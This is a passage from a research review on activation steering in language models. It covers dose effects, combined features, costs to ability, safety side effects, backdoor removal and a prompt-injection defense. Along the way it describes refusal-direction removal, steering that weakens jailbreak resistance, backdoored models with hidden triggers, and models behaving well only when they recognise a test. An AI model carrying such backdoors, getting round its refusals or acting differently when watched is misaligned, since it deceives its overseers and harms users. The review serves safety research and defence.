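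This may not be a serious problem for a rough map of which components matter. Rushing and Nanda argue that influence is so unevenly distributed that even a large underestimate rarely makes an important component look unimportant, though it can affect borderline cases. The problem is more serious for someone who ablates a safety-relevant feature, sees little change and concludes that the model doesn't use it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights may be part of the reason a model keeps refusing after someone removes its refusal direction, but they haven't tested this.

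The results also show that a behavior can have a concentrated core while many other units oppose it. The opposition is uneven. The formula for the effective number of controllers, applied to the sizes of the slopes, gives the equivalent of about seven equal counterweights for Llama's 18, between four and five for Mistral's 11, and only two for Qwen's nine. Qwen's strongest counterweight lowers the verdict margin by about 2.9 in the untouched model, more than half as much as reversing both core neurons does. A search only for neurons that support correct verdicts would miss this counterweight, even though changing it could noticeably strengthen or weaken the model's judgment of what is true.

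## Strong and combined interventions

A control coefficient measures the effect of changing one part slightly without intervening on the others. Steering often breaks both conditions, because researchers push activations well outside their usual range and may change dozens of latents at once. For simple enzyme chains, Small and Kacser's formula predicts the effect of a large change from the coefficient. Nobody appears to have found a comparable formula for language models, so researchers have to measure the effects of strong and combined interventions directly.

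### How the effect depends on the dose

As the dose rises from zero, the behavior usually changes little at first and then becomes more common over a limited range. Beyond that range it levels off, or the text breaks down. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this curve with a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, here between texts with and without some concept. Adding it with dose α changes the probability of each possible next word:

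new probability = old probability × e^(αM) / total

M is the average log-probability of the word after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Suppose the concept is joy and only three words are possible, "ecstatic" with M = 2, "happy" with M = 1 and "Tuesday" with M = 0:

| Dose | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "Tuesday" | Both joyful words |
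|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

As the dose increases, the probability of the concept as a whole rises steadily along an S-shaped curve. But the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" has a higher M and eventually takes most of the probability. At a dose of 4 the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time, so the text is on topic but useless.

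Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out how much steering harms the model's predictions of ordinary text. For small doses, the loss grows with the square of the dose, so a tenth of the dose does a hundredth of the damage. The slope at zero is therefore zero, and measuring it alone would miss the harm. At very high doses, normalization in a real transformer makes the steering vector dominate everything else in the residual stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. In tests on eleven language models, the concept curves were mostly S-shaped, and the loss rose and leveled off as predicted.

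At high doses the behavior often becomes less common again, because incoherent text doesn't express it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that most personality traits were expressed most strongly at low to moderate doses, while coherence kept falling as the dose rose. A few traits that concern style or formatting were expressed more strongly with stronger steering. The usable range can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. At a dose of 1, all 313 replies were coherent, but only one was misaligned. At a dose of 3, only 20% were coherent, and at 5, only 1%.

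The dose at which an effect begins also differs between latents. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest dose at which a latent raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points. It tested latents that are more often active on safety-related prompts and that had some effect on the model's output. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 latents reached this threshold at doses between 2 and 10, and none did at 1 or below. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 did not reach it even at the highest dose, 20. The paper's keyword test recognized only 57.5% of refusals, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

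Latents whose directions lie close to many others tended to need smaller doses (rank correlations of up to −0.55). Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along neighboring directions, which may also promote refusal. If so, steering with a single latent is to some degree a combined intervention, and the 88 successes don't mean that 88 latents control refusal independently.

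A higher dose can also produce a different behavior instead of more of the same one. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a latent in Gemma 2 2B that is active when the model points out that it is an AI. At a dose of −200, the share of replies with these disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective voice, with phrases such as "we could say", rose from 6% to 100%. The text was otherwise about as varied as usual. Steering a similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B replaced the disclaimers with dreamy philosophizing, but only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition. The usual automatic checks had flagged none of these replies as broken, so published ranges of usable doses may be too wide. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen and found no other coherent switch in behavior.

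### One vector for four tasks

The most extreme case comes from Hewitt (2026), *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single steering vector that he adds at four different strengths, each of which steers the model toward only one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that steer toward different tasks, and their sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

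Hewitt's vectors violate two assumptions that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. The first is that moving further along a direction gives more of the same concept, and the second is that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Ordinary neurons are enough for this. Suppose one ReLU neuron activates when the activations' value along a direction exceeds 1, and a second, with twice the weight and the opposite sign, activates when it exceeds 2. If a third neuron cancels what remains above 3, the three together have an effect only between 1 and 3. Other neurons can do the same for other ranges, so the effect of pushing the activations along the direction depends on the range in which their value ends up.

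One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. He found them by gradient descent, which can exploit any quirk of the network, whereas averages and SAE latents come from activations the model produces by itself. Hewitt sees no reason to consider averages and latents more natural. Averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and trained vectors steer better with less damage to the text. He invites anyone who disagrees to give a precise definition of naturalness and show that it excludes his counterexamples.

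The reply is strong as a warning to people who use steering. A developer who tests a vector at one strength can't assume it does the same thing at another, and trained vectors are among those developers would want to use. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, also found that vectors from four steering methods hardly ever match the SAE latents for the concepts they are meant to represent. Across 950 concepts, the right latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The SAEs could be at fault, but the result means deriving a vector from ordinary activations doesn't guarantee that it has a clear meaning.

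The reply is weaker as a claim about how models normally work. How well a vector steers is weak evidence of whether the model uses it, as the handbrake example showed. A reasonable candidate for the definition Hewitt asks for is to count only changes that stay within the range of activations that ordinary prompts produce. Che and Li's swaps do this, and Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight-line responses within such a range. Hewitt's experiments show that vectors with several meanings exist, but they don't measure how often a researcher would come across one without searching for it. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

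### When two features matter only together

Moving several features at once can have effects that no test of a single feature would find. Suppose that two features, a and b, each have a value of 0 or 1, and that the model refuses when D, the log-odds of refusal, is positive. In one network either feature is enough for refusal, and in another the model needs both:

either is enough: D = 8 × min(1, a + b) − 4

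both are needed: D = 8 × max(0, a + b − 1) − 4

| a | b | D if either is enough | D if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose both features are active in the first network. Removing either a or b alone changes nothing, but removing both turns a firm refusal into compliance. Attribution doesn't help, because the gradients for both features are zero. A researcher who tested each feature separately would conclude that neither controls the refusal, although together they control it completely. In the second network, a researcher who starts with both features at zero and adds them one at a time would make the same mistake.

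Testing every pair of latents would solve this problem for pairs, but an SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and larger groups can interact too. The problem is more serious if features in real models often interact this strongly.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the combined effect of several latents can be predicted by adding up their individual effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and drew 384 random subsets. For each subset, they kept its latents, removed the rest of the 16 and recorded a score such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted a fixed effect for each latent and checked how well the sum of these effects predicted the score for subsets they hadn't used in the fitting.

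In three models and six tasks, the sums of single effects explained between 92 and 98% of the variation for the median prompt. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of subsets in all 18 cases. Interactions were usually stronger in early layers, where more of the network comes after the intervention. For fact recall in Mistral 7B, single effects left 27% of the variation unexplained at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, the effects became more additive in eight of nine cases, as we would expect from smaller changes.

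These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that testing one latent at a time is safe. Ma and colleagues' single effects are averages over many subsets, in which about half of the other latents are missing. In the invented network where either feature is enough, removing a doesn't change D if b is present and lowers it by 8 if b is absent, for an average of 4. Adding up such averages explains two thirds of the variation, even though removing either feature alone from the intact network has no effect. The sums in Ma and colleagues' study left so little unexplained that interactions this strong can't dominate among the 16 latents, but the study doesn't cover the thousands of less active ones.

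The effects of individual latents predicted the results of steering much less accurately. Ma and colleagues took 16 latents that other researchers had selected to improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and steered with 1,024 combinations of them. Individual effects explained only 36% of the variation in accuracy, and including pairs raised this to 61%. The 16 latents belong to 16 different layers, so steering an early layer changes the activations that are steered in later layers. Accuracy also changes only when the top answer changes, which makes it less additive than a score. The two experiments therefore differ in more than the kind of intervention. Still, choosing a combination of these latents by their individual effects would often give a poor one.

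Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a group of three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, all associated with introspection and philosophy, that resembles the first invented network. When any one of them was suppressed at a dose of −500, the model still gave intact instructions for making tomato soup or changing a tire. Suppressing all three at that dose produced recipes with a normal layout but meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. An automatic check found such codes in 7 of 72 replies.

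Suppressing three latents moves the activations further than suppressing one, so the total distance might have caused the codes. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried other interventions that distort the activations about as much. Random directions produced the codes in 6 of 2,400 replies. Five other groups of three latents produced them in none of 360, although they often damaged the text in other ways. The codes therefore depend on which latents are suppressed. One of the original latents at twice the dose produced codes in 1 of 90 replies, but that comparison is less certain because the two confidence intervals touch.

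### Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A latent's effect can also depend on the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If a latent works like a control knob, these changes should point in roughly the same direction each time, even if their size varies. The researchers studied three kinds of SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

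The researchers first tested latents that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. About 19% had effects that stayed within or nearly within a few dimensions, and they found no simple pattern for most of the rest. They also tested 239 latents that are reliably active when the model copies a word, follows a rule or translates. Most were specific to one task, though a few recurred in several. Only three of the 239 had a consistent direction of effect.

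The second group still mattered for the tasks. On questions the model had answered correctly, removing 20 latents selected for rule-following cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing similar random sets left it at 92% on average. A latent that helps with copying should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on the scores will differ even if it has the same function each time.

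Hoang and colleagues' test is stricter than a safety researcher needs. A latent could make the model refuse in every context, but they would not count it as consistent if it changed thousands of other token scores inconsistently. They also tested only one layer of one small model and didn't study refusal. Their result does rule out the assumption that a latent with a clear label will normally change the output in the same way everywhere. Stronger steering can make the effect more uniform, but partly because the prompt then matters less. In the extreme case described by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the prompt has no effect on the output.

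### One feature or several at equal strength

Biochemists found that changing several enzymes together, in the right proportions, can raise the flux through a metabolic pathway far more than changing one. A fair comparison between steering several features and steering one has to keep the total change to the activations the same size. Three perpendicular steering vectors of length 1 add up to a change of length √3, or about 1.73, so a group of features may have a stronger effect only because the total change is larger.

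If the effects add up, splitting a push of fixed length equally among several directions helps only when the added directions are effective enough. Suppose a push of length 1 along the best direction raises the log-odds of refusal by 1, and the same push along a second, perpendicular direction raises them by s. Splitting the push equally moves the activations by 0.71 along each direction, for a total effect of 0.71 × (1 + s). This beats the best direction alone only if s is above 0.41. Splitting the push among sixteen perpendicular directions, all as effective as the best one, would quadruple the effect.

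Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment comes closest to a fair test. They amplified the three philosophical latents in Qwen and counted how often philosophical words appeared in recipes and other practical instructions:

| Latents amplified | Dose for each | Replies with philosophical words |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 0% |
| One | 1,000 | 56% |
| Three | 500 | 89% |

At the same strength per latent, steering three latents appears to succeed where steering one fails completely. At roughly the same total strength, the gap narrows to 89% for three latents against 56% for one. That difference is still real, but both interventions made the text highly repetitive, so neither is usable for steering.

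Other experiments let the total strength of the intervention vary, and their results are mixed. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained to use software tools. They used crosscoders, which are like SAEs but are trained on two models at once. In one crosscoder, steering a single latent raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, as much as steering all seven latents of its kind. In another, the best result was a 70-point rise from steering 33 latents. Each result comes from only 40 prompts, and the researchers chose the best steering strength for each group of latents. The same ability can thus seem to be controlled by one latent or by 33, depending on the crosscoder.

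Adding more latents often stops helping. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), some single latents in Gemma 2 9B steered better than all the selected latents together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) varied the number of latents from 100 to 1,500 and found that success rose quickly, then leveled off or fell. Choosing latents with similar directions, without increasing their number, improved success by up to 4.5 percentage points, but usually by less than two. All these latents were selected because they correlated with the behavior, so many may have had little effect on it or the wrong effect.

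Steering several layers at once helps only if the changes to each layer are coordinated. *CircuitSteer* (2026) combined SAE latents from several layers whose directions are aligned, and reduced toxic text with little damage to fluency. Ordinary steering vectors at the same layers had no benefit and ruined the text. *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that steering at all layers helped some models and not others. *CircuitSteer* is the closest parallel to the coordinated enzyme changes. However, Kacser and Acerenza could calculate the right proportions from the fluxes alone, while researchers who steer models still have to find them by trial and error.

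Steering toward two different behaviors at once is harder still. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried several ways of applying two vectors together. Each reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and often one trait dominated. The angle between the vectors explains part of the interference. In one layer that *ORBIT* (2026) examined, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so adding an equally long "expert" vector cancels 45% of the push toward concise writing. The vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46, so adding one strengthens the push toward the other by almost half. A developer who combined a vector for honesty with one for caution would need to check whether they cancel or reinforce each other.

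## Tests of steering as a safety tool

Steering that changes a model's behavior in an experiment may still be too unreliable to serve as a safeguard. A safeguard has to work on nearly every input, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard also has to work on inputs unlike those the developer tested, including ones written to defeat it, and leave the model's other abilities and safeguards intact.

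Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested fluency or general ability. Two at least partly tested closely related behaviors, such as whether a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. None tested whether those related behaviors hold up under adversarial prompts.

When steering fails, distributed control is only one possible reason, and the alternatives predict different results:

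| Explanation | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|
| Many parts share control | Even the best single direction has a limited effect, and adding others helps |
| The direction is a poor estimate | A direction computed in another way works better |
| The direction overlaps with other features | Side effects grow with the overlap and shrink when it is removed |
| The push is too strong | A weaker push keeps most of the effect and does much less damage |

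These explanations can also combine. If a latent has only a small share of the control over a behavior, a developer using that latent alone will have to steer strongly to change the behavior, which may damage the text.

### How reliably steering changes the behavior

Tan and colleagues published an early test, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, in 2024. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, cite it as finding that the effects of steering vary greatly and generalize poorly to inputs unlike those used to compute the vector. They also cite AxBench, a large benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), as a reason to doubt that steering has practical advantages over prompting. According to Goyal and Daumé, comparisons in AxBench also favored ordinary steering vectors over SAE latents.

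AxBench, however, tests for less than a safeguard needs. The model has to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answer, even if this makes the answer irrelevant or senseless. A method could do well on that task and still be too imprecise for safety work.

Steering sometimes hardly changes the behavior. In a test of risk-taking rather than a safety behavior, steering along Walsh and Barkett's direction for settled losses left the median wager unchanged. The test used 648 prompts and strengths from −50 to 150. The steering was probably strong enough to affect the model, since it disrupted the format of some answers.

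Either distributed control or a poor direction could explain this failure. To check the direction, Walsh and Barkett steered the model with a closely related one while asking it to classify each scenario as a paper outcome or a settled one. Steering toward "settled" raised the share of scenarios it called settled from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. A direction that captured how the model tells the two apart should have changed its answers much more. But even without steering, the model was right only 52% of the time, about chance, so it may barely use the distinction in its answers. If so, no direction for the distinction would control the wager, and the failure would not show how widely control is shared. The check is also imperfect because some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

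### What steering costs in ability

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the side effects of steering systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on a test of medical knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 latents.

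Within the range, two latents lowered the model's scores for social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. One of them, labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance", reduced the score for age bias by 17% and the score for disability bias by 7% without making the answers less accurate. Other latents had effects one wouldn't expect from their labels. Raising the strength of a latent for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a latent for immigration shifted them by only 4%.

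Steering too strongly is unlikely to have caused these side effects, since they appeared at strengths that left accuracy largely intact. Overlap between features is a more plausible cause. The labels may also be misleading, because they describe the texts that activate a latent, not its effect on the output.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much worse side effects. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that takes a description of a behavior, finds several SAE latents associated with it and chooses a value for each. They used it to steer two Llama models toward 14 behaviors, including being humorous, concise, authoritative and misleading, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another language model scored the answers out of 5 for the requested behavior and for coherence.

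| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Steering | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

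Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. But prompting barely changed the behavior, by 0.2 points in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one, which may be part of why it preserved accuracy. A fairer comparison would measure how much accuracy each method loses when they all change the behavior by the same amount. The experiment does show that this kind of steering lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points while increasing the behavior by less than half a point more than prompting did.

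The drop in accuracy also varied widely between behaviors. The smaller model answered 25% of questions correctly when steered to be educational and accessible, which is what guessing among four options would give, and 61% when steered to be concise. The behavior scores mostly clustered at the two ends of the scale, so an intervention tended to work completely or not at all on a given question.

The most likely cause of the lost accuracy is that the steering was too strong. Excessive steering typically makes text incoherent, and the least coherent answers were correct only 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for the most coherent. Formatting may explain some of the loss, since Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it as requested. They evaluated the edits that the tool chose, so their results don't show whether weaker edits would have produced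 most of the intended behavior with less loss of accuracy.

### When steering weakens other safeguards

A model can keep its general abilities and still become less safe. Goyal and Daumé tested for this in steering meant to reduce needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five ways of computing a steering direction on four chat models, using 256 training examples. These included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that steering would preserve those refusals. They chose the steering strength that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones on a validation set.

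They then ran the checks that a careful developer might run, and added one more, in which they put 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 combinations. These are the results for the simplest method, the difference of averages:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies when jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
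| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would probably still approve the steering, at least for three of the models. Scores on knowledge and math tests hardly changed either, with one exception.

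Goyal and Daumé attribute this to overlapping representations. In Qwen, they found that activations for jailbroken harmful requests lie close to those for harmless ones, as expected, since a jailbreak disguises a harmful request. Steering the model to answer more requests in that region will therefore also make it answer the disguised ones.

For the two Llama models, a simpler explanation accounts for most of the results. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a safe reply by 1 on every harmful request, jailbroken or not. A rate of 97% then falls to 92%, and a rate of 55% falls to 31%, close to the measured 93% and 27% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The same shift would take the smaller Llama from 95% to 87% and from 92% to 81%. So these models may have lost about as much of their tendency to refuse plain harmful requests as jailbroken ones, but the usual test can't detect the loss because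 they refuse plain requests by a wide margin. This calculation is rough, since each rate is an average over requests of varying difficulty. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen and Gemma, whose safe replies to plain harmful requests hardly changed or became more common. Their results must involve something specific to the jailbroken requests, and overlap is a plausible cause.

The problem also occurs outside refusals. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on a supplied document when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. This worked, but it made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant documents.

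Steering toward a trait with no obvious connection to refusal can have similar effects. Li and colleagues computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering toward self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak. Adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

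That is an extreme case. Steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but often by more than 30 with one, and by 57 in the worst case. Some vectors reduced unsafe answers, by up to 50 points. One of these, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so it doesn't count as a safety improvement.

Li and colleagues could predict most of these effects from how a vector aligned with the refusal direction. Vectors pointing against that direction made the model less safe, and vectors pointing along it made the model safer. For one type of jailbreak, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the differences between vectors in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained almost nothing.

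A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety very well, but the overlap accounts for only a small part of that effect. When Li and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lies along the refusal direction, the average effect on safety shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Similarly, one of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested makes the steering direction perpendicular to the direction for refusing truly harmful requests, but it still lowered resistance to jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points.

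Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues' work on cones suggests, so that a vector pointing against the best-known one tends to point against the others too. Alternatively, later layers may rebuild the component that the researchers removed. The first explanation would mean that control over refusal is distributed, but only across a handful of directions. To test it, researchers could subtract all the refusal directions from each steering vector and see whether the side effects disappear. If they do, developers would have a practical way to make steering vectors safer.

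### Switching off backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it, so a way to switch it off without knowing the trigger would be useful. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, gives the example of people who use models with the refusal direction removed. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, are labeled as modified in this way. Whoever modified one could also have added a backdoor, and a user would have little chance of noticing.

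A November 2026 paper tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The first direction tested came from earlier work at Anthropic, which had shown that simple probes can detect models with backdoors. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but this method requires knowing the trigger, which leaves little need for steering.

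The success of the trigger-based direction suggests that the first direction was a poor choice for steering, even if it is useful for detection. The failure across a family is weak evidence about whether control is distributed within any one model, because each backdoor could depend on a single direction that differs from model to model.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success under easier conditions. Their steering vectors made about 80% of backdoored responses safe, which is still far from dependable for a defense. They also learned a mapping between the activations of two models from the same family and used it to transfer vectors from one to the other, which worked for 96% of the vectors. But both models had learned the backdoor from identical data, and a defender couldn't assume that about a model of unknown origin.

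A user might try to recover the trigger first. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows what harmful action to look for, but not what sets it off. They trained a steering vector to produce the action, then compared the vector with SAE latents to guess the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

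Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. This casts some doubt on the range of steering strengths that Anthropic found to be harmless in 2024, because both of its ability tests were multiple choice. Anthropic listed this as a limitation of the study.

### Steering with single neurons

Researchers can also steer a model without any training by using the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons without labeled examples. They based the selection on the passages that activate each neuron, automated descriptions of those passages, and the concepts that the neuron's output vector promotes. In open models, these vectors steered behavior about as well as trained methods.

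This result is useful when labeled data is scarce, and it weakens the idea that steering fails because neurons are the wrong units. But it doesn't make neurons dependable safeguards, because they only match the kind of trained methods that weakened resistance to jailbreaks in Goyal and Daumé's tests.

The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that successfully steering a model may reveal little about what normally controls its behavior. It tested each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by pushing the activations up and then down along that neuron's vector, asking the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it claimed to be a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

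Pushing any one of at least 17,000 neurons changed the model's identity. The size of the pushes explains this better than the idea that each of these neurons controls identity. The pushes were between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the experimenters grouped the prompts differently for processing, which should make only tiny numerical differences. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 that the experimenters reran appeared again in every grouping. The experiment used only one question, so it doesn't show whether pushing the same neuron would change the model's identity in an ordinary conversation.

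*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports an experiment on how many neurons it takes to reproduce the effects of safety training. Patching the activations of about 5% of the neurons restored over 90% of safety performance across several tests, without affecting general ability. In a model with 350,000 neurons, 5% is 17,500. A smaller set might do almost as well, but the result is far from control by a single neuron. Many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness, with different activations for each purpose. In this case, a simple safety control is hard to build both because so many neurons are involved and because turning them all up or down would risk improving safety at the expense of helpfulness, or the reverse.

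### Where steering has held up

Steering doesn't have to make a model less capable. Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B and mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck repeating itself. Astra checked the model's outputs and confirmed that this was a serious problem. It then wrote short examples with and without repetition, computed a direction from them and edited the model's weights accordingly. The model's math improved significantly. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that this edit is equivalent to a form of steering in which the dose depends on the current activations:

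x′ = x + (s·x)v

Here v is the fixed direction and s is a second vector that determines how hard to push. Training s improved the results further. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard whether or not the model needs correcting, whereas this kind of edit can leave activations almost unchanged when s·x is small. Astra's short artificial examples also gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own outputs did. Some of steering's failures may therefore come from a poor estimate of the direction.

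The best evidence for steering as a safeguard concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) computed a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent follows such an instruction. The defense subtracts this direction from the model's activations as it reads each token returned by a tool, such as a search result. The edit is always on, so an attacker can't avoid it by fooling a detector. Russinovich kept a direction only if it passed predetermined tests of its causal effect and of the abilities the model retained.

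Russinovich tested the defense on five open models from five developers, with 8 to 106 billion parameters:

| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks not used in building the defense | 21–100% succeed | 0–17% succeed |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents | 10–49% compromised | 0.6–7.9% compromised |

The models kept 93 to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. Among the other defenses tested on capable models, those with lower rates of compromise either reduced usefulness by 22 to 89% or required retraining the model.

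Russinovich also tested attackers who adapt to the defense, which few studies of steering do. One such attacker succeeded 67 to 73% of the time against the undefended models. Steering cut that rate by roughly three quarters in the two models that Russinovich tested most thoroughly. Attacks that used the model's own gradients succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes. None of 2,052 older human-written attacks worked, but this is a weaker test because the people who wrote them weren't trying to defeat this defense. An automated search for persuasive wordings succeeded in 3 of 18 cases.

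Several differences may explain why this defense did so much better than the steering that Goyal and Daumé tested. The defense changes the activations only for text from tools, where the model should almost never obey instructions, so it is less likely to disturb other behavior. Refusal is harder because the model has to treat two similar requests from the same user differently. Russinovich also selected the direction by its causal effect, which avoids steering with a direction that merely correlates with the behavior. At least for this narrow task, subtracting a single direction stopped most attacks in all five models.

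The defense was much less effective against attacks that leave the agent's task alone and alter a detail of an otherwise legitimate action. The defended models resisted only 13 of 18 such attacks. Russinovich could read the model's decision from its activations at the moment it wrote the altered detail, but not at the earlier points he examined, and none of the steering he tried removed it. For such cases, he recommends a safeguard outside the model that tracks where each detail of an action came from.

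## Steering in safety audits of released models

Outsiders can edit the activations of open models, but only the developers can edit those of the largest commercial models. Anthropic steers its Claude models as part of the safety tests it runs before a release, and reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

Most of this steering concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. To check for this, researchers can suppress the model's representation of being tested, repeat the test and see whether the model misbehaves more.

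Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an inspection of SAE latents in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had found that evaluation awareness on alignment tests rose sharply over the later stages of training.

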